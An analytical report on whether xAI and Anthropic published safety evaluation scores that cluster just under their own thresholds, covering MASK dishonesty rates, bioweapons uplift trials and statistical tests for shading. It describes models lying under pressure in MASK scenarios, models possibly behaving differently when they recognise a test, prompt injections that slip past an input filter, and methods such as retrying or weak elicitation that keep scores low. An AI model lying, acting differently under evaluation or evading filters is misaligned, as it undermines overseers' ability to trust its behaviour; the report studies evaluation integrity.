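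Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added "tracked capability levels" for significant but not severe harm, which are also defined in words rather than numbers. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) found that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026. A review in the newsletter Frontier Risk, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this version an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

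OpenAI's thresholds may change next. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards from research to release, such as sandboxes and monitoring. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic is also considering another update to its policy to preserve human control over the development of new models.

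### How many usable pairs are there?

The two xAI limits give at most two usable pairs of score and threshold per model, so the cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast could supply up to four. The weapons tests in the Claude Opus 4 card could supply up to eight more, if every test that produces a score also has a numeric threshold. The three cards would then supply up to 12 pairs. Later cards add to the total, but they come from the same two companies.

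These counts are rough upper limits, calculated for this report from the published documents. A developer with a count of zero may still publish relevant scores, but it gives no numerical threshold to compare them with.

| Developer | Threshold | Numeric? | Matching scores published? | Usable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Release limits, August 2025 to June 2026 | Yes: below 50% on MASK and below 5% on restricted questions | Yes, in model cards | Up to 2 per model |
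| xAI | Risk tiers, from 30 June 2026 | No | No | 0 |
| Anthropic | Evaluation thresholds in system cards | For some evaluations | Yes | Up to 8 from the Claude Opus 4 weapons tests |
| Anthropic | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Yes, but not for a test score | No | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Alert thresholds | No published number found | Scores only | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | Critical and tracked capability levels | No | Scores only | 0 |
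| OpenAI | High and Critical | No | Scores only | 0 |

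## Do xAI's dishonesty scores cluster under its limit?

Four of xAI's published dishonesty scores lie within ten percentage points below its 50% limit, and none lies within ten points above it. Shading results to stay under the limit would produce this pattern, but chance would also produce it one time in sixteen if each score were equally likely to fall on either side. The calculations below are illustrations, and the result depends heavily on which scores we count.

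### What MASK measures

MASK, on which xAI (2025) required a dishonesty rate below 50%, has 1,000 questions. In the Grok 4 card, xAI describes three steps for each one:

1. Put the model in a situation where lying would be to its advantage, and record its answer.
2. Ask about the same fact in a neutral setting, to find out what the model believes.
3. Check whether the answer and the belief agree.

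In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it says yes to the tourist but no in the neutral setting.

The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Evasive answers and answers on subjects where the model has no consistent belief do not count as dishonest. A model could therefore lie on 49% of the questions, evade 40%, answer 11% truthfully, and still meet xAI's limit.

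xAI's reason for using MASK is that a tendency to deceive may make it more likely that people lose control of a model. The connection is loose. A model that misleads a tourist because its instructions push it to do so is not pursuing an aim of its own, and a model with hidden aims might answer every MASK question honestly. xAI also warns in the framework that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

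xAI leaves its safeguards on when it runs MASK, because the test measures a behaviour rather than a dangerous capability. It removes them when it tests for dangerous knowledge, to find out the most the model can do. One safeguard is a line telling the model to be honest, which xAI adds to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. In the Grok 4 Fast card, xAI reports that such a line would cut the dishonesty rate from 47% to 21% with reasoning on, and from 63% to 54% with it off.

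### The published scores

The seven scores in this table come from xAI's cards for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast, and from its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The margin is the score minus 50, so a negative margin means the score is below the limit.

| Model | Date of card | Version tested | Dishonesty rate | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
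| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | With an instruction to be honest | 43% | −7 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | Final release version | 71.9% | +21.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | With reasoning | 47% | −3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Without reasoning | 63% | +13 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | With reasoning | 49% | −1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Without reasoning | 46% | −4 |
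| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | Single agent, modified MASK | 27% | −23 |

In none of these cards does xAI mention the 50% limit or say whether the model met it.

Grok 4.1 with reasoning scored closest to the limit, at 49%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a model whose true rate was 49% would score 50% or more on a fresh set of similar questions about one time in four. xAI's rule does not account for this uncertainty, so 49% was enough to pass.

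The score for Grok 4.20 is hard to compare with the others because xAI used a "modified version" of MASK and doesn't describe the changes. xAI still prints the result beside Grok 4's 43% and concludes that the new model is significantly more honest. It gives no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because MASK has to replace the system prompt, which interferes with each copy's instructions.

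xAI then changed the test again. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on "MASK-Rectified", and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives 1.90%. (xAI corrected the Grok 4.6 card's MASK result five days after the card's original date.) The new grading does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That is a reasonable correction for questions like the one about the zoo, where it is debatable whether the model is lying or acting. But it means that these two scores can be compared with each other and not with the earlier ones. xAI gives no score on the original MASK for either model, so an outsider can't tell how much of the fall from 27% to 0.67% came from the grading and how much from greater honesty.

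The MASK-Rectified scores would not belong in a bunching test even if the grading had stayed the same. xAI published both cards after 30 June 2026, when its framework without numeric limits took effect. In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI says it tracks the score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

### Counting the scores on each side

With so few scores, the binomial test is the only practical choice. The results depend on the window and on what counts as one score.

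| Scores counted | Below 50% | Above 50% | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Within 10 points | 4 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Within 15 points | 4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Within 25 points, including the modified test | 5 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Within 10 points, one score per model | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Within 10 points, leaving out Grok 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.125 |

None of these results is significant at the 5% level. The ten-point window gives the lowest p-value, but there is no particular reason to prefer it to a fifteen-point window, which also includes the 63% score for Grok 4 Fast without reasoning.

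Counting one score per model is stricter because the two modes of Grok 4.1 share most of their training, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. But it also requires choosing how to score a model with two modes. The count of three to none uses the 47% for Grok 4 Fast and ignores the 63%. If we averaged each model's modes instead, Grok 4 Fast would score 55%, the count would be two to one, and the p-value would be 0.5.

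The limit also lies near the middle of xAI's scores, whose median is 47%. If xAI's models tend to score in the high forties, most will fall just below 50% without anyone steering them there, and the coin-toss assumption is wrong.

This result is weak evidence either way, because one more score could make it statistically significant or move it well away from significance. Another score within ten points below the limit would make the count five to none, with a p-value of 0.031. A score just above the limit would make it four to one, with a p-value of 0.19. The table lacks scores for at least two models. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning* refers to a separate model card for that model, and Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists Grok 4.3.

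### The limit may have followed the first score

The best reason to leave out Grok 4 is that xAI published the limit on the same date as the model card, so it may already have known the model's score. Nolan (2025) had criticised the model's release more than a month earlier, on 17 July, in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. If xAI knew that the score was 43%, it is unlikely to have chosen a limit of 40%.

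In that case, Grok 4's score just under 50% reflects how xAI chose the limit and isn't evidence of whether xAI adjusted the score. xAI might also have picked 50% because it is a round number, without looking at any result.

xAI added the instruction to be honest to Grok 4's system prompt and reports only the score with the instruction in place. It says that adding the system prompt "sharply reduces" deception. If the instruction lowered the rate by more than seven points, Grok 4 would have been at or over the limit without it. That seems likely, because a similar line lowered Grok 4 Fast's rate by 26 points with reasoning and by nine points without it. Reporting only the lower score would not be dishonest, since customers got the model with the instruction included. But xAI could move a score across the limit by editing a few sentences, and it controlled both the score and the limit in August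 2025.

### xAI released a model at 72%

Six days after the date on its framework, xAI reported that Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. It released the model anyway and gave three reasons in the card:

- The high rate may be partly due to safety training that teaches the model to answer every request without a clear intent to do something prohibited.
- xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns".
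- The model was weaker than Grok 4 on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, so xAI thought it posed a low overall risk.

The first reason may explain the score, but it doesn't bring the score under the limit. The other two are arguments for an exception, and the framework had no exception for coding models or weaker models. xAI also undercuts its second reason in the same card, where it says it ran the general safety evaluations because people can use Grok Code Fast 1 as a general-purpose chat model. And it is odd to exempt a coding agent from a limit meant to reduce the risk of losing control, because an agent that edits files and runs code can act on more than a chatbot can. xAI might have had a good case for changing its rule, but it released the model without acknowledging that it had broken the rule.

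The 71.9% is nevertheless evidence against shading. If an honesty instruction had lowered the rate by 26 points, as it did for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning, Grok Code Fast 1 would have scored about 46%. The instruction might not have worked as well on a different model, but xAI could easily and legitimately have tried it, and it published the high score instead. It was similarly open about Grok 4 Fast. The main results table in that model's card gives 47% and 63%, the rates with the system prompt xAI deployed. The lower rates appear only in the text, in advice to software developers who need a more truthful model.

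These two releases also weaken the reason to expect a cluster. Within a month of announcing the limit, xAI had released one model that scored over it and another that scored over it in one of its two modes. If a score of 72% doesn't stop a release, xAI has little to gain from lowering a score from 52% to 49%.

The incentive may have grown later, since publishing a score that breaks your own rule invites criticism. Both modes of Grok 4.1 came in just under the limit in November. xAI says it trained this model to be honest and that the training lowered its dishonesty rate, although both modes still scored worse than Grok 4. Such training, shading or luck could each have produced these two scores.

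### The 5% limit on restricted questions

The framework's other numeric limit was an answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry. No card from the period when the limit applied clearly reports this rate.

The row that looks most like a test of xAI's limit on answering restricted questions is the "answer rate" for harmful requests. It was 0% for Grok 4, and for Grok 4.1 it was 7% with reasoning and 5% without. Both Grok 4.1 rates would break the limit if this were the right test, but the requests cover a wide range of crimes, from fraud to hacking, and are not the restricted questions. The two models' rates also aren't comparable, because xAI disclosed in the Grok 4.1 card that it had mistakenly run only the English requests for its earlier cards, although the set covers six languages.

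The nearest match is a separate set of results for Grok 4.1's input filter, which tries to block restricted questions before they reach the model. The filter missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry questions. When the questions included a prompt injection (text designed to trick the filter), it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions.

These figures measure only the filter. The model might still refuse a question that the filter misses, so its answer rate on the same questions should be no higher than the filter's miss rate. On that reasoning, Grok 4.1 met the limit for plain questions. For questions with a prompt injection, the answer rate could be above or below 5%, and the framework doesn't specify whether such questions count.

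For Grok 4.20, xAI says that the filter refuses "almost all" direct requests but gives no figure. After the limit was gone, xAI reported results that were more comparable to it. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 failed to refuse 2.1% of dangerous biology questions and 3.3% of dangerous chemistry questions. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 refused all of them.

The filter's 3% and 0% shouldn't be counted with the four MASK scores near the limit, even though including them would make the count six to none and lower the p-value to 0.016. A rate can't go below zero, so every model that meets a 5% limit is within five points of it, however safe the model is. A window of ten points would count even a perfect score as suspiciously close.

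## Do Anthropic's scores cluster under its evaluation thresholds?

Anthropic's published scores do not cluster on the safe side of its thresholds. In the system cards it published between May 2025 and February 2026, nine scores lie within 10% of a threshold on the safe side and eleven on the unsafe side. One near miss still deserves attention because it came from a trial with serious consequences and fell short by less than 2%. The calculations below are illustrations based on the published numbers.

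### What a score above the threshold means

Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out evaluations, in which a score below the threshold is evidence that the model lacks a dangerous capability. A score above the threshold means only that the test can no longer rule the capability out, not that the model has it, as Anthropic explains in the card for Claude Opus 4.5. A few tests are rule-in evaluations, which have a higher threshold, and a score above it is evidence that the model has the capability.

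The evaluations inform decisions about two levels of safeguards. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties. ASL-4 is for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. A separate threshold concerns automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after considering all the evidence.

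For the automated biology tests on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training, and published the highest score. Some snapshots had no safety training, so they would not refuse dangerous requests. Both practices tend to raise the published score, so a developer that wanted low scores would avoid them. Anthropic used a single earlier snapshot for the trials with human participants because those trials take longer.

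### The scores and their thresholds

The table includes results for which the cards give both a score and a numeric threshold. The number in brackets is the score divided by the threshold, or the threshold divided by the score where a lower score means a more capable model, as with forecasting errors. A number below 1 therefore always means that the result is on the safe side of the threshold.

| Evaluation | Threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
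|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified | 50% | 36.7% (0.73) | 39.5% (0.79) | 46.7% (0.93) | 47.2% (0.94) |
| Kernels: speeding up low-level code | 100× | 41.7× (0.42) | 72.7× (0.73) | 252× (2.52) | 427× (4.27) |
| Time-series forecasting, hard version (error) | 5.3 | 5.8 (0.91) | 6.15 (0.86) | 5.71 (0.93) | 5.86 (0.90) |
| Time-series forecasting, easier version (error) | 5.8 | – | – | 5.66 (1.02) | 5.76 (1.01) |
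| Improving a weaker model on a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.675 (0.75) | 0.625 (0.69) | 0.975 (1.08) | 0.975 (1.08) |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4× | 1.88× (0.47) | 2.99× (0.75) | 16.5× (4.13) | 34× (8.50) |
| Control of a four-legged robot | 1 | 0.35 (0.35) | 1.25 (1.25) | 1.62 (1.62) | 1.75 (1.75) |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests | 90% | 50.0% (0.56) | 64.4% (0.72) | 93.7% (1.04) | 98.2% (1.09) |
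| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 17.1% (0.19) | 9.4% (0.10) | 69.4% (0.77) | 65.8% (0.73) |
| AI research tasks, suite 2 | 0.6 | 0.365 (0.61) | 0.355 (0.59) | 0.604 (1.01) | 0.612 (1.02) |
| Removing near-duplicate data, successful trials | 20% | 27.6% (1.38) | 32.6% (1.63) | – | – |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 80% | 55% (0.69) | 83% (1.04) | 84.5% (1.06) | 79% (0.99) |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 80% | 63.5% (0.79) | 72% (0.90) | 91.2% (1.14) | 90% (1.13) |
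| Bioweapons knowledge, questions out of 33 | 27 | 17 (0.63) | 17 (0.63) | – | – |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1% | – | – | 47.7% (2.16) | 48.3% (2.19) |
| Bioinformatics | 62.3% | – | – | 73.2% (1.17) | – |
| Bioweapons acquisition trial, uplift | 2.8× | 1.70× (0.61) | 2.53× (0.90) | – | – |
| Virology protocol trial, uplift | 2× | – | – | 1.97× (0.985) | – |
| Virology protocol trial, critical failures | 4.5, later 1.8 | – | – | 5.8 (0.78) | 6.6 (0.27) |

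Uplift is how many times better people do with the model than people who have only the internet. The 5.3 threshold for the hard forecasting test comes from the Opus 4.5 card, because the earlier card describes it only as matching an expert's program. The long-form virology tasks have two thresholds, 50% for ruling ASL-3 out and 80% for ruling it in, and the table uses the higher one. Every score on these tasks is above 50%.

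Claude Sonnet 4.5 adds two results, 89% and 88% on the virology tasks, which are 1.11 and 1.10 times the threshold. Anthropic did not give this model a full assessment because it was not "notably more capable" under the company's policy, but applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway.

The biology test on evading DNA screening has no single number to compare with its threshold. A model reaches the original threshold if, for at least one of ten pathogens, it can design DNA fragments that would assemble correctly and get past several of the screening methods that DNA suppliers use. Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 could do one or the other but not both. Opus 4.6 could not reliably do both either, although Anthropic had changed the exact criteria by then.

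### How the choice of scale changes what is near

xAI's dishonesty scores were all percentages, so subtracting 50 from each gave a usable margin. Subtraction doesn't work for Anthropic's results, because one is a 252-fold speed-up and another is 21 out of 45 software problems. Dividing each result by its threshold puts them on one scale, but how close a result appears to its threshold still depends on the units.

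The forecasting test shows how much the gap between a result and its threshold depends on the scale. On the hard version, Opus 4.5 had an error of 5.71, against a threshold of 5.3. Dividing the threshold by the model's error puts the model 7% short. But Anthropic also converts errors into scores with the formula exp(−error/30), which gives 0.827 for the model and 0.838 for the threshold, so on that scale the model is 1.4% short.

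Ratios can also misrepresent difficulty. In the kernels test, Anthropic estimates that a human expert would need about 8 hours to reach a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold one, so a 50% higher score takes about five times as much work.

An alternative is to measure the distance to the threshold in standard errors, which indicates whether chance could have put the score on the other side. The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified has 45 problems, so Opus 4.5's score of 46.7% has a standard error of √(0.467 × 0.533/45), or 7.4 percentage points. The score was 3.3 points below the threshold, or about 0.4 standard errors.

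The standard error is harder to calculate for the bioweapons acquisition trial because uplift is a ratio of two uncertain averages. Anthropic reports averages of 25% ± 13% for the group without a model and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, but doesn't define the ± figures. If they are 95% intervals, each group's standard error is about 6.6 points, and combining the two on a logarithmic scale gives a 95% interval for the uplift of roughly 1.4× to 4.4×. The reported 2.53× is then also about 0.4 standard errors below the 2.8× threshold.

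| Result | Distance by ratio | Distance in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench subset | 7% below | 0.4 below |
| Opus 4, bioweapons acquisition trial | 10% below | 0.4 below |
| Sonnet 4, bioweapons acquisition trial | 39% below | 1.7 below |
| Sonnet 4, near-duplicate data | 38% above | 0.9 above |
| Sonnet 4, bioweapons knowledge | 37% below | 3.5 below |

Sonnet 4's scores on near-duplicate data and bioweapons knowledge are almost equally far from their thresholds by ratio, but only the near-duplicate data score is close in standard errors. That test had a low threshold, so a small difference in percentage points became a large ratio. Its standard error was also large, because Sonnet 4 made only 29 attempts.

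Standard errors are the better scale for judging a single near miss, but they are less useful for a histogram because the published figures allow even a rough estimate of them for only about ten of the 60 results. For many of the AI research tasks, Anthropic reports the best score from several runs, and a maximum has no simple standard error.

### The histogram and the binomial test

On the safe side of the threshold, 14 of the 60 ratios are below 0.7, 10 are between 0.7 and 0.8, 1 is between 0.8 and 0.9, and 9 are between 0.9 and the threshold. On the unsafe side, 11 are between the threshold and 1.1, 4 are between 1.1 and 1.2, and 11 are above 1.2. A histogram of these bins has a hump that covers both sides of the threshold.

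The Burgstahler–Dichev statistic is 0.9 for the bin just below the threshold and 1.3 for the bin just above. Neither is significant, and shading scores to fall below the threshold would have made the statistic for the bin above it negative.

The binomial test gives the same answer for most ways of counting:

| Scores counted | Safe side | Unsafe side | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5% of the threshold | 2 | 6 | 0.96 |
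| Within 10% | 9 | 11 | 0.75 |
| Within 20% | 10 | 15 | 0.89 |
| Within 10%, without the compiler and text-based tasks | 9 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Within one standard error | 4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Trials with human participants, uplift within 10% | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The fourth row deals with a distortion that favours Anthropic. A model can't pass more than 100% of the compiler tests, so any model that beats the 90% threshold lands just above it, by at most 11%, however capable it is. The text-based task probably has the same ceiling. xAI's 5% limit on restricted questions has the same problem on the safe side, where scores can only fall between 0% and 5%.

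In the last two rows, more scores fall on the safe side of their thresholds. The count within one standard error leaves out most of the scores just above a threshold, because the cards don't give enough information to calculate their uncertainty. It also assumes that the virology protocol trial was about as uncertain as the bioweapons trial. The final row has only two human trials, too few to establish a pattern, so they are worth examining individually.

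None of these p-values is significant, and all of them treat the scores as independent, although they come from only five models.

### The virology trial for Opus 4.5

In this trial, experts with PhDs wrote a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. One group could use Opus 4.5, and the control group had only the internet. Anthropic had registered two thresholds in advance and would treat meeting either as an important signal of growing capability. The group with Opus 4.5 had to score more than twice as high as the control group or average fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

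The uplift was 1.97×, which Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described as extremely close to the threshold. The group with the model scored 0.668 on average, which implies about 0.339 for the control group. Doubling the control group's score would have required 0.678, about 0.01 more.

Anthropic does not report an uncertainty interval for the 1.97× uplift. If its relative uncertainty matched that of the bioweapons trial, the 95% interval would run from about 1.1× to 3.4×. A result of 1.97× would then be almost no evidence of whether the true uplift was above or below the 2× threshold.

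The result was further from the other threshold. Participants with the model averaged 5.8 critical failures, and Anthropic thinks even one would probably make a protocol unusable.

The length of the trial also affected the uplift. Participants had four days, compared with two in an earlier trial of Opus 4, and the control group scored higher than the earlier one. The figures for Opus 4 imply that the earlier control group scored about 0.274. Dividing Opus 4.5's score of 0.668 by 0.274 would give an uplift of 2.4×, well over the threshold. Anthropic was right not to do this, because both of its new groups had the extra time, but the example shows how the choice of trial length can move an uplift across a threshold without anyone changing a score.

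In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic gives different figures for the same Opus 4.5 trial, with an average score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures. It doesn't explain the change in that card, and the Opus 4 figures are the same apart from rounding. If the control group still averaged 0.339, the uplift would fall to 1.8×. The new average moves the model away from a threshold and the new critical failure figure moves it slightly nearer to one, so the revisions don't suggest a consistent effort to make it look safer.

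Anthropic had more reason to stay under the threshold here than in the other near misses, because this one concerned ASL-4. It concluded that Opus 4.5 did not need ASL-4 safeguards, but conceded that the case for ruling them out was "less clear" than it would like. Still, a single score just under a threshold is weak evidence of shading, since an unshaded score that close to the threshold would fall below it about half the time.

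### Near misses that changed nothing

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both narrowly missed the threshold on the hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, which contains real software problems that would take an engineer more than an hour. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 problems and Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average, while the threshold required solving more than 22.5. Opus 4.6 was only slightly better than Opus 4.5 on this test, so its near miss adds little to any suspicion raised by the first.

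Anthropic also had little to gain from either result. The threshold is part of a checkpoint for software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic says it had already met the checkpoint's requirements, including ASL-3 security, so a score of 23 would not have triggered new safeguards.

Such a score can come out low for innocent reasons. An automated review of the Opus 4.6 research and software tests found grading failures and problems with the format of submissions. Anthropic argues that these barely matter because it ran 30 trials and usually reported the best one. That argument doesn't apply to the SWE-bench subset, where the score is an average, so every failed run lowers it. Anthropic does not say whether the subset had such failures.

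A better prompt might have raised the score too, though probably not by enough. On the full SWE-bench Verified, a prompt that told Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and write its own tests raised the score from 80.8% to 81.4%. The model's score on the hard subset was almost three percentage points below the threshold.

Opus 4.6 also scored 79% on the first virology task, one point under the rule-in threshold for ASL-3. Anthropic described this score as at the threshold and counted it among those the model had "crossed or met". The model was going to have ASL-3 safeguards anyway, so Anthropic gained nothing from its scoring below the threshold.

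### Why Opus 4 got ASL-3 safeguards from a score under the threshold

In the bioweapons acquisition trial of May 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups used Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5× or more would add significant risk.

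Opus 4's uplift was 2.53×, inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged this too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 and released the model with ASL-3 safeguards. Other results also supported that decision. Red-teamers found substantially more risk in parts of the weapons pathway, and Opus 4 had passed the rule-in threshold on the first virology task.

This decision is the strongest evidence in the cards against shading, because Anthropic could have cited its own threshold and released Opus 4 with weaker safeguards. The decision also applied the "cannot rule out" rule, which puts the working threshold below 2.8×. If ± means a 95% interval, the measured uplift would have to be about 1.7× or less for Anthropic to be 95% confident that the true uplift was below 2.8×.

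Sonnet 4's uplift was 1.70×, and Anthropic released the model under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Anthropic did not use this formula, so the match is probably a coincidence. But Anthropic discloses that the trial used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that was "likely less capable" than the final model. Using that snapshot probably lowered a score that helped decide which safeguards the model needed, so of all the choices in these cards, it most resembles shading.

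The snapshot probably did not change the decision. The final model would have needed an uplift far above 1.70× to match Opus 4. Sonnet 4 also scored well below 80% on both virology tasks, and the consulting firm Deloitte judged it clearly less capable than Opus 4 in red-teaming. Still, Anthropic did not publish its cutoff for "too close", which was somewhere between 1.70× and 2.53×.

### Results Anthropic could have made look safer

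Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on the second suite of AI research tasks, just above the threshold of 0.6. The score is a weighted average, and Anthropic chose the weights based on each task's quality and coverage of important research skills. Slightly different weights could probably have brought the score below 0.6. Anthropic reported that the model had passed the threshold, then had to rely more on a staff survey to argue that the model could not replace a junior researcher.

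On the kernels test, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and manages its work) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Both results are above the threshold of 100, but the lower one is below Opus 4.5's 252 and alone would have made progress look stalled. Anthropic published both and used the higher one to argue that its case for ruling out the research threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model".

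Anthropic's summaries are sometimes more reassuring than its scores. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic says the model had "just barely reached" the thresholds for AI research. That fairly describes a score of 0.604 against a threshold of 0.6, but not the kernels result, at 2.5 times the threshold, or the training speed-up, at four times the threshold. A bunching test uses only the scores, so it would miss this kind of understatement.

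In a staff survey for Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to the software around it. Five thought this was likely or already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and each either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic reported the result as none out of 16.

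Some of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent, so it was reasonable to check. But Anthropic does not report questioning the other eleven, who had given the reassuring answer. Following up only on the alarming answers can only reduce their number. Anthropic disclosed the original count, so readers can judge for themselves. The survey had no numeric threshold, so it could not appear in a histogram.

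### Thresholds that moved or disappeared

Anthropic changed one threshold after a model came fairly close to it. In the virology protocol trial, it lowered the threshold from 4.5 critical failures for Opus 4.5 to 1.8 for Opus 4.6, after more analysis and advice from experts. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which is 2.1 away from the old threshold and 4.8 away from the new one.

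The new threshold may well be more realistic, since a protocol with four critical failures would almost certainly not work. Anthropic had also warned in the previous card that it might revise the threshold. But changing the threshold affects the histogram in the same way as changing the score, by moving the result further onto the safe side.

Other thresholds disappeared as models passed them. Anthropic said it would discontinue the first AI research suite, which includes the kernels, forecasting, training, robot and compiler tests, because Opus 4.6 had passed most of its thresholds. For Opus 4.5, the median productivity gain estimated in the staff survey had to be below threefold. The survey had no numeric threshold for Opus 4.6.

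Anthropic's incentive to stay under the research threshold had also weakened. In November 2025, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic would have to do much of the same work either way, so it had less reason to dispute a borderline score.

The later threshold about doubling the pace of AI progress is harder to connect to a score. The closest figures in these cards are staff estimates of their own productivity gains, with a median of 100% for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Individual estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. Even if the median estimate is accurate, the pace of research might not double, because experiments also take time and computing power. Anthropic had begun to measure the acceleration of its research more directly, but it gave no numeric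 estimate that we could compare with a doubling.

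## Would a developer that shaded its results leave a cluster?

Whether shading leaves a cluster depends on how the developer kept the score low. Retrying an evaluation until the result falls below the threshold leaves a break in the histogram there. Testing every model weakly can lower scores much further and leave no break. Honest developers can also produce a cluster, for example by retiring each test once a model crosses its threshold.

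### Retrying until the score is low enough

The closest research concerns p-hacking, in which researchers try several statistical analyses and report a favourable one. They want a low p-value, usually below 0.05, much as a developer wants a low risk score. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2022) compares two strategies. A researcher can run analyses one at a time and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, or run them all and report the lowest.

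A developer could do the same with prompts, graders or versions of a model saved during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 models face a limit of 50%, and that each prompt's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 45% and 55%. The developer has a second prompt with an independent score. If both scores are over the limit, it reports the lower one.

| Reported score | One prompt only | Second prompt only after a score over the limit | Always the lower of two prompts |
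|---|---|---|---|
| 45–46% | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| 46–47% | 10 | 15 | 17 |
| 47–48% | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 48–49% | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 49–50% | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| 50–51% | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 51–52% | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 52–53% | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 53–54% | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 54–55% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Models under the limit | 50 | 75 | 75 |

Both strategies get 75 models under the limit instead of 50, but only stopping early leaves a break in the counts at the limit. When the developer stops early, the count stays level below the limit, then drops from 15 to 9 across it. When the developer always reports the lower score, the count falls by two at every step, including the one across the limit.

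The size of the break depends on q, the chance that a single attempt comes out over the limit. With two independent attempts, the density just below the limit is (1+q)/(2q) times the density just above it, according to the formula that Elliott and colleagues derive. The ratio is 1.5 if q is 0.5, as in the table. It rises to 3 if q is 0.2, but then only one model in five needs a second attempt.

The break appears even though the developer can't choose the second score. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* explains why, using the example of students who may retake an exam only if they fail. No student can be sure of passing the second time, but those who narrowly failed get new scores, while those who narrowly passed keep theirs. A developer that reruns a test after a score of 50.1% but not after 49.9% creates the same kind of break.

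Whether the extra scores also pile up next to the limit depends on how much each attempt changes the result. In one example from Elliott and colleagues, two analyses nearly always gave similar p-values, and a separate peak formed just below 0.05. Replacing a grader might move an AI score by only a point or two, so only models at 51% or 52% would get under the limit, and they would end up at about 49%. A prompt that changed scores by more would spread them out instead of leaving them clustered near the limit.

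Always reporting the lowest result is much harder to detect. For p-values, Elliott and colleagues use statistical theory to calculate how many very low values honest research could produce, then check whether there are more. Even so, the excess was barely visible in one of their examples. There is no such theory for AI risk scores. A binomial test with a five-point window would compare 75 scores with 25 in the table, but Elliott and colleagues leave such tests out of their comparison because a distribution of honest results can also trigger them.

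### Weak elicitation

A developer can also keep scores low by never trying hard to raise them. It can allow only one attempt per question, leave out useful tools or count a formatting error as a failure. If it makes these choices before it sees any score, there is no reason to expect its scores to cluster near the limit.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, treat an evaluation as a search for the highest level of danger a model can reach. The tests can miss a danger but never invent one, so the result is a lower bound. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, a model whose true level is y gets a result of at least x with probability

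1 − exp(−k·(y − x))

where k measures the sensitivity of the tests. The result falls short of the true level by 1/k on average.

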